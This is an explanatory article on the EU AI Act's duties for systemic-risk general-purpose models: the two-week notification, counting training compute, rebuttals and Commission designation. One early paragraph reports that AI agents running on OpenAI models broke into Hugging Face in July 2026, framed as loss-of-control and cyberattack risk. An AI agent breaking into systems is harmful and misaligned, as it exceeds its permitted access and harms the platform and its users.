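# Notification and pre-market documentation for systemic-risk AI models under the EU AI Act

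## The law, the Code and the regulator

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models that developers build these products on, and it places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, those classed as "with systemic risk".

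Two duties fall due before or around a model's release. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model meets the legal condition for systemic risk, or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. If it has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, it must also send a report on the model's risks, the Safety and Security Model Report, to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

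### Models and systemic risk

The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In a chatbot, the model is the trained network, and adding a chat window and other components makes it a system. Chapter V covers the model.

Article 3(63), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their provider places them on the market.

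"Significant generality" doesn't specify anything measurable, so the European Commission has supplied a rough test. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says that much compute is about what it takes to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The test is only indicative, so the category may exclude a large model that does one narrow job and include a smaller one with broad abilities.

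The class of models with systemic risk is much smaller. Article 3(65), in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The European Commission describes systemic risks more briefly as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

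The separate class exists mostly because of the part about the value chain. Thousands of products may depend on one model, and a dangerous capability in the model can appear in all of them, while the firms that built the products may have no way to find or remove it. It therefore makes sense to put the duty on the one company that can. In principle the class moves with the state of the art, but models enter it mainly by exceeding a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which stands until the Commission amends it.

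In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described the episode as a real-world example of the type of risk the Act was meant to address, and reported experts' warnings about two dangers in it, loss of control over advanced systems and the use of models for cyberattacks.

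### What Articles 51 to 56 do

Chapter V has six articles.

- Article 51 defines the class. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to it if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above the compute threshold, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.
- Article 52 sets the procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52* page covers the two-week notification, the provider's right to argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, the Commission's power to designate a model, and a public list of the models in the class.
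- Article 53 contains the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. On the European Commission's *Article 53* page these are technical documentation, information for the developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.
- Article 54 obliges providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before they place a model on the market.
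- Article 55 adds the duties for models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating the risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model and its physical infrastructure secure.
- Article 56 provides for codes of practice.

A provider of a model with systemic risk must comply with both Article 53 and Article 55. Open-source providers normally don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream developers, but under Article 53(2) this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

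The notification is the only document that Chapter V itself requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to send the Commission without a request or an incident. A provider must draw up the technical documentation under Article 53 and keep it current, but sends it to the AI Office only on request and so may never send it. Incident reports are due only if there is an incident. The much fuller Model Report is a requirement of the Code.

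### Act, guidelines and Code

Three texts govern what a provider does, and they differ a good deal in force.

The Act binds every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 52 therefore applies even to a company that has refused to sign the Code.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out in July 2025, shortly before the duties began to apply. They cover questions that the Act leaves open: when a model is general-purpose, when it has systemic risk, who counts as its provider, and what counts as placing it on the market. They contain the 10^23 test and the rule of thumb that a company which modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that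 the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. A provider can therefore act on its own reading, but the Commission, which investigates and fines providers, has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The University of Cambridge and the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, have begun a scholarly commentary on Chapter V. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says in the Institute's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. The definition above is also in tension with the duty to notify. It excludes models still in development, but the duty can arise as soon as a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, which may be well before the model is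 finished.

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts prepared its three chapters in a process open to companies, researchers and civil society. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. It contains nearly everything in the Code that affects a release decision.

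The European Commission and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For companies that sign it, the Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means and report to the AI Office what they have done. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these companies may face more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

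Signing the Code does not give a provider legal immunity. The Code's opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a company could follow every measure and still, in theory, lose a case. Article 53(4) reserves the stronger protection, a presumption of conformity, for providers that comply with a European harmonised standard, and it lets providers rely on a code only until such a standard is published. A signatory may withdraw at any time. It would then no longer be bound by the commitments that exist only in the Code, such as the Model Report, but would keep every duty in the Act.

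### Who has signed

The European Commission's list of signatories to the Code had 21 names on 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta has not signed, as Soares reported at the end of July 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

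The number 21 overstates how many companies will ever write a Model Report. Providers that neither have nor intend to build a systemic-risk model can choose whether to sign the safety chapter, and the public list doesn't show who signed which chapters, apart from the note on xAI. Several of those listed are small firms that may never come near the compute threshold. The pre-release duties matter mainly for the few large developers, and Meta is conspicuously absent from those on the list. Meta must still notify the Commission like any other provider, but it doesn't have to write a Model Report in the Code's form.

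### The dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, so a provider that placed a new model on the market after that day had to meet all its duties from the start. But Article 113, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delayed Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, by a further year. The European Commission described that year as a period of collaboration. If a signatory had not yet carried out all its commitments, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and not regard it as having broken the Code.

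The period ended on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to investigate providers formally, order corrective measures and impose fines. Under the one remaining transitional rule, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This rule matters less as providers release new models.

On 27 July 2026 a law amending the Act took effect, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744). It postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not move the dates for general-purpose models. Only one of its 43 amendments to the Act changes Articles 51 to 56, and it replaces a single paragraph, Article 56(6).

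Under the old wording, still visible on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The new paragraph removes that power, and with it one way of giving the Code standing beyond the companies that choose to sign it. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The European Union's legislators explained in recital 41 that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity.

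### The AI Office

The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models and acts through the AI Office. Legally the two are the same body, because the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

The AI Office is fairly small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had publicly urged the Commission to use its new powers early, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, roughly the size of the compliance team alone. She wanted them to concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The Digital Omnibus added a sentence to Article 64 under which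 the AI Office is to have adequate resources, also without prejudice to the budget procedure.

Under the Act, some high-risk AI systems need a third-party conformity assessment before they go on the market. The Digital Omnibus has made the AI Office responsible for that assessment for systems under its own supervision. Chapter V requires no such assessment for systemic-risk models. The provider sends a notification and, if it has signed the Code's safety chapter, a report, but neither document is an application for permission. This raises the question of whether these duties can stop a release or only inform the regulator that one is coming.

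## Counting training compute and notifying within two weeks

At present, a model's training compute determines in nearly every case whether its provider must notify the Commission. The provider estimates the compute itself and often has to do so before training begins, because the two-week deadline can start as soon as the provider plans a training run large enough to cross the threshold.

### High-impact capabilities and the threshold

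Article 51(1)(a) covers any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It doesn't mention compute. The standard is relative, so it moves as models improve. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that it has no fixed level of capability in mind.

On its own, this would be hard to apply. A provider would have to compare its model with those of its leading competitors, using technical tools and benchmarks that the Commission has yet to specify in delegated acts, the secondary legislation through which it can change certain details of the Act. Article 51(2) adds a simpler test by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but it combines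 model size and the amount of training data in a single figure that a provider can estimate fairly easily, before there is any model to test.

A provider above the threshold can still argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Until a delegated act adds other tests, the Commission recognises only two triggers for notification: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. This is narrower than the wording of Article 52(1), which ties the duty to notify to the condition in Article 51(1)(a), high-impact capabilities. On the text alone, a company that matched the best models with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP would seem to owe a notification. Under the Commission's reading it does not, and it is up to the Commission to notice the model and designate it.

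### The threshold against real models

Few public compute figures exist for named models, because developers of proprietary models don't officially publish them. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade press article, cites an estimate from the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. That is nearly four times the threshold. According to Digital Magazin, the Commission places models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class in a similar range, though these figures are also estimates. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the first Gemini models that December, so the threshold was fairly close to the frontier when the EU's legislators agreed on it at the end of 2023.

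In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an April 2026 comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. That many models are unlikely to all be among "the most advanced", so the presumption now probably covers a good number of models that don't fit the definition behind it.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. There is no sign that it has done so, and the threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's website.

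The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to work out how to classify models. The European Commission (2025) lists a study of training compute thresholds among the six resulting reports. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission was then planning to brief the member states that September. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that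 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

Raising the compute threshold would solve only part of the problem, because it would remove mediocre models from the class but also exempt more of the efficient, capable ones. A speaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that many models probably exceed the current threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek has shown that a company can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The speaker therefore wanted benchmarks and other indicators of capability alongside a revised threshold, which Article 51(3) allows.

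A threshold that catches too many models would do harm mainly because crossing it also brings the Article 55 duties, which cost a small developer far more than notifying the Commission.

### Which compute counts

The Commission set out its rules for counting compute in an annex to the guidelines. For the lower test of 10^23 FLOP, which decides whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts the cumulative compute, which is broader. Under Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, this includes compute used for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long initial run on a very large dataset that gives a model its general abilities, and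 fine-tuning is later, usually much shorter training. As a general rule, the Commission says providers should include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Compute spent on | Include it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
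| Training existing model weights that the provider merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the provider discards | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to copy (distillation) | No |
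| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Exploratory research is excluded because it improves the model only through what people learn from it. If a team spends 10^24 FLOP finding a better training method and then trains its model with that method, only the compute used to train the model counts. Public synthetic data is also exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet.

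The exemption for distillation is probably the most important one. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses it to train a smaller model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model may come close to the parent on many tasks but stays well under the threshold. If the parent generates private training data for the smaller model, the company must count the compute used to generate that data, but not the much larger amount used to train the parent.

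The annex has no explicit rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. The compute for updating the parameters clearly counts. A provider would have a weak case for excluding the compute for generating the attempts, which should also count under a literal reading of the general rule because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and are in effect private synthetic data.

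Later updates can also push a model over the threshold. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the large pre-training run, including development after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The count therefore doesn't reset when the provider releases a new version built on the same pre-training run. If a model had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP at release and the provider used another 2 × 10^24 on updates, the model would cross the threshold while already on the market. A provider might dispute this because Recital 111 mentions only activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission expects providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

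### Estimating from parameters and tokens

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, and the annex describes two. The architecture-based approach starts from the model's design and multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. In a forward pass the model processes data and makes a prediction, and in the backward pass the training software works out how each parameter should change.

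For large language models of the common "dense" transformer type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission accepts a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model reads. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens gives

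6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 20% above the threshold.

D counts tokens each time the model trains on them. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. You can also solve the formula for D to check a published figure. For Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

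The shortcut isn't suitable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (10^13) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, well below the threshold. If the provider entered all trillion parameters, it would get 6 × 10^25 and notify a model that doesn't meet the condition. The provider should instead use the longer method and count the operations performed in each pass.

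Synthetic data needs a separate calculation. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for generating all 100. Suppose our 200-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens and the provider trains on a tenth of them. Generating the tokens needs only forward passes, so it takes roughly 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^12) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on the 100 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of the total comes from generating text that was discarded, and a provider that counted only the tokens it trained on would miss it.

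### Estimating from hardware

The hardware-based approach ignores the design of the model and starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds for which they run, H the peak number of operations that each chip can theoretically perform per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Sixty days are 5.184 million seconds, so

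10^4 × (5.184 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

This cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second and would reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, on the 29th day.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results. If it uses several types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so using faster, less precise arithmetic does not reduce the total.

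The Commission assumed 50% utilisation in its illustrations. In one, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 5.6 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### The 30% margin

An estimate is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, the true figure lies within 30% of it. The provider must document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. The generous margin is justified because the provider may be estimating a run that hasn't happened yet.

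For some models, however, the 30% margin of error extends to both sides of the 10^25 threshold. An estimate of 1.2 × 10^25, for example, allows for a true value anywhere between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^25. If the estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24, the model is below the threshold even if the true value is 30% higher. If the estimate is over about 1.43 × 10^25, the model is above the threshold even if the true value is 30% lower. Between these two figures the provider can't be sure, so a model estimated at 9.5 × 10^24 could actually be above the threshold. The Commission doesn't ask the provider to add a safety margin. The provider notifies if its estimate meets the threshold and otherwise keeps a close watch on its compute.

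### Companies that modify someone else's model

When a provider trains its own model further, it adds the new compute to the existing count. Under the Commission's test, another company that trains the model further becomes a provider itself if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

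The limit is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on an extra 100 billion tokens takes ten times as much compute for a 200-billion-parameter model as for a 20-billion-parameter one, though the two models may change to a similar degree. A fixed limit would therefore be stricter for companies that modify large models.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. This substitute is usually stricter than the real limit. For Llama 3 405B, a third of the estimated training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the substitute.

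If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier exceeds the limit, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. In 2025, the Commission thought that few modifications would be this large and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The rule leaves a small gap. If an original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a second company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the additional training is less than a third of the original, so under the indicative criterion the second company isn't a provider and has nothing to notify. The original provider didn't do the extra training and may not know about it. This can happen only if the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP,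 and the Commission could still rely on its underlying test. I don't expect such cases to come up often, though open models of about that size are an obvious starting point for other developers.

### When the two weeks begin

Under Article 52(1) the provider must notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The main duty is to notify without delay, and two weeks is the outer limit. A company that has a firm estimate on the first day but waits until the thirteenth to notify could therefore be in breach, even though it met the two-week limit. The notification consists of little more than a number and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it, so there are few good reasons to take the full two weeks.

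The period starts either when the model meets the requirement, which happens at a definite point during training, or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger is less clear because the phrase doesn't specify who must know or how certain they must be.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, providers can know before training is complete whether a general-purpose model would meet the threshold, because training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance. The provider is therefore the one who must know, and it usually knows from its own plan.

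The Commission goes further in its guidelines. It reasons that planning and allocation take place before the large pre-training run, so providers should estimate their compute before they start it. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two weeks begin. The Commission also says that a notification may be necessary once the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement, which is a lower standard than knowing that it will. A provider could argue before the Court of Justice that the Commission has read the text too broadly, but it would have little reason to, since notifying early is a very small burden.

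With the 10,000-chip run from above, and dates invented for the purpose, the sequence looks like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The provider allocates the chips and estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 16 March | Last day for notifying |
| 1 April | Pre-training starts |
| 29 April | The model crosses 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 May | Pre-training ends |

Under the Commission's reading, the provider must notify before the model exists. This is about two months earlier than 13 May, which would be the deadline if the period began only when the model crossed the threshold. The Article 55 duties apply from 29 April, when the model meets the condition, regardless of when the provider notifies.

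The early deadline is meant to give the AI Office time. According to Recital 112, the information helps the office anticipate which models will come onto the market and start talking to their providers. The recital considers this especially important for models that a provider plans to release openly, because compliance measures may be harder to implement after release. For example, the AI Office can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

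Article 52 doesn't require the provider to wait for an answer to its notification before starting or continuing training.

The notification duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies that had already trained a systemic-risk model for later release, or were training or planning one, to notify within two weeks, by 16 August, even if their estimates were months old.

### What the notification contains

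Article 52(1) requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For a notification based on compute, the Commission asks in particular for two things:

- the estimated compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information

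A provider that wants to argue under Article 52(2) that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk must send its arguments with the notification. A company that modifies another provider's model gives the same information.

A notification for the example above could fit on a page. It would contain the compute estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the hardware formula, the number and type of chips, the planned duration and the reason for assuming 40% utilisation. The Commission's list doesn't include a planned release date, test results, dangerous capabilities or safeguards, and the provider wouldn't have most of this information before pre-training. The AI Office learns that a large model is coming and roughly how large it is, but has to obtain everything else by other means.

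Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines prescribe a form or channel for the notification. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission, while recital 112 refers to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training, and a provider that cooperates will presumably already have a contact at the AI Office.

### Extended runs, late revisions and missing notifications

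A provider can miss the deadline by accident, most easily when its plans change. Suppose it books the same 10,000 chips for 25 days. The estimate is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't have to notify. On day 20 the results look promising, and management extends the run by ten days, which raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25. The provider now knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify by day 34. The two weeks don't restart when the model crosses the threshold on day 29. Someone in the company therefore has to recognise that a decision to use the chips for longer can trigger a legal deadline.

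An estimate can also turn out to be wrong although the plan stays the same. If the chips in the 25-day run achieve 50% utilisation instead of 40%, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The provider isn't at fault for the original estimate, which was within the permitted 30% margin, but it must notify once its records show that the run will cross the threshold. Because the Commission tells providers to monitor actual and expected compute closely, the provider can't wait until training is over to check those records. Unless it has documented its assumptions, it would have trouble proving when it learned of the change.

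The most serious failure is not to notify the Commission at all. If the Commission learns about a systemic-risk model in some other way, it may designate the model under Article 52(1), and the provider may face a fine. Failing to notify doesn't postpone the provider's other duties either. In the Commission's view, they apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the designation, so a provider that the Commission discovers a year later may have been in breach of Article 55 for most of that year. The Commission has been able to take decisions under Article 52 since 2 August 2025.

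It is less clear how the Commission would find out that a model had crossed the threshold. Outsiders can usually only estimate training compute. This is easier for open models, because their parameter counts are visible and their developers often disclose the amount of training data. For a closed model close to the threshold, an outside estimate would have a large error. I doubt a leading developer would try to hide a model several times over the threshold. The doubtful cases will be nearer to 10^25, where a provider can choose among defensible assumptions and has a reason to prefer those that keep its model below the threshold.

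### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. The Act sets no date for the first edition. Web searches in early October 2026 found no official list and no public record of any notification. Providers may still have notified the Commission, because they have no duty to announce their notifications and the Commission must keep confidential what it obtains as a supervisor.

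Still, the duty to notify had by then applied for fourteen months, during which developers had released many large models. Some gaps in a list would be legitimate, because the transitional rule still covers models from before August 2025. Protecting trade secrets could justify leaving out a compute figure or an unannounced model, but it is a poor reason to withhold the name of a model that anyone can already use.

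Without an official list, the public can't check whether a company has notified its model, and researchers who suspect that a model has crossed the threshold can't tell whether the Commission already knows. Companies that modify other providers' models also need to know which models have systemic risk, because if they don't know the original training compute, their compute limit is 100 times higher for those models than for others. A list would be the simplest way for them to find out.

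## Contesting the classification, and designation by the Commission

Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The provider can contest the classification by sending the Commission a rebuttal with its notification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

### What a rebuttal must show

Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model meets the condition for classification as a systemic-risk model may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated". If they aren't, and the provider hasn't shown that the model presents no systemic risk, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them.

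The burden of proof is on the provider. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it will check whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a provider that raises only some doubt will probably lose.

The word "exceptionally" reflects the Commission's view that models above the threshold typically present systemic risks. The threshold now probably covers many models behind the frontier, so the exception could become fairly common. As long as the threshold stays at 10^25, a rebuttal is the only procedure in Article 52 that providers of these models can use to have them removed from the systemic-risk class.

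A provider's best argument is usually that its model falls short of the most advanced ones and so doesn't have high-impact capabilities. The Act ties systemic risk to those capabilities, so a model without them can't pose a systemic risk. The Commission accepts this argument, although it fits the wording of Article 52(2) poorly. Read literally, that paragraph is about models that have high-impact capabilities but pose no systemic risk for some other reason. But without the Commission's broader reading, Article 52 would offer no way to rebut the presumption based on compute.

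It is much harder to argue that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. In its view, the model still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider fulfils its duty to mitigate it. Otherwise, a provider could use its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them. A model with high-impact capabilities but no systemic risk is hard to think of, and the guidelines give no example of one.

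It can be hard to distinguish a safeguard from a characteristic of the model. A filter that blocks questions about viruses is clearly a safeguard. But if the provider removes virology papers from the training data, the model may never learn the subject, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on capabilities. The provider could reasonably cite the removal as evidence of what its model can't do, though it would have to show that the model lacks the knowledge.

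### Evidence and timing

Because the notification is often due before pre-training, the provider may have to prove what a model can't do before the model exists. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts of benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, in which a developer trains smaller models and extrapolates from their scores. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training techniques, the tools the model will use and its context length (how much text it can process at once).

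The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a stronger case than one whose model used 10^26.

Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the provider's arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of these steps.

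A rebuttal does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties for systemic-risk models apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only on the day it informs the provider. A company that stopped assessing risks while it waited could therefore be in breach for the whole period. The only real advantage comes from filing early, because the extra duties presumably never begin if the Commission accepts the arguments before the model crosses the threshold.

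### A hypothetical rebuttal

Suppose a company plans to train a language model for public administrations, mostly on legal and official texts in the EU's 24 languages. The model will translate, summarise, answer questions and draft letters, but will be poor at programming, mathematics and science. The company estimates that training will take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company should first check whether its model is general-purpose at all, because a rebuttal suits a model that is general-purpose but not very capable. The Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which isn't general-purpose, however much compute went into training it, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. If the company's model could only translate, the same reasoning would probably apply, and the company would have nothing to notify or rebut. But the model can do several quite different things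 with language, so the company would be unwise to rely on this argument.

The company has already trained three small models on the same mix of data. On a programming benchmark they score as follows (all figures are invented):

| Training compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 12% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 19% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 26% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds seven percentage points. The full model will use 13 times as much compute as the largest of the three, or about 1.11 tenfold increases, so its forecast score is 26 + 7 × 1.11 ≈ 34%. If the leading models score 85%, the company has a good argument, at least on programming.

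One benchmark wouldn't be enough. The Commission could object that scores don't always rise so steadily, or that later fine-tuning could improve them a lot. It would also want to see the results for translation and legal drafting, where the model may well match the best models. The guidelines leave open whether a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the best models in one field but trails them in all others. It would help the company to include these results and explain why excellent legal translation doesn't create a risk of large-scale harm.

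Suppose a model crosses the threshold on 17 May and the Commission accepts the company's rebuttal on 1 September. The company has the duties of a systemic-risk provider from 17 May until 1 September. If it later trains the model intensively on programming, it must notify the Commission again, because the facts behind the decision have changed substantially. It must also do so if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. In either case, the Commission can reverse its acceptance.

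### How the Commission designates a model

Under Article 51(1)(b), a general-purpose model is also classified as having systemic risk if the Commission decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. This matters most for capable models below the compute threshold, such as a small model distilled from a much larger one.

The Commission can also designate a model that its provider should have notified but didn't. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page has the legislators' explanation, which also covers models that nobody previously knew to meet the requirements. The effects depend on the route by which a model enters the class:

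| Route into the class | When the duties begin | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets the condition and the provider notifies | When the model meets the condition | Rebuttal, sent with the notification |
| The Commission designates a model that the provider failed to notify, under Article 52(1) | When the model met the condition | No reassessment procedure in Article 52 |
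| The Commission designates a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, under Article 52(4) | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months |

For a designation under Article 52(4), the Commission must take into account the seven criteria on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* page:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens
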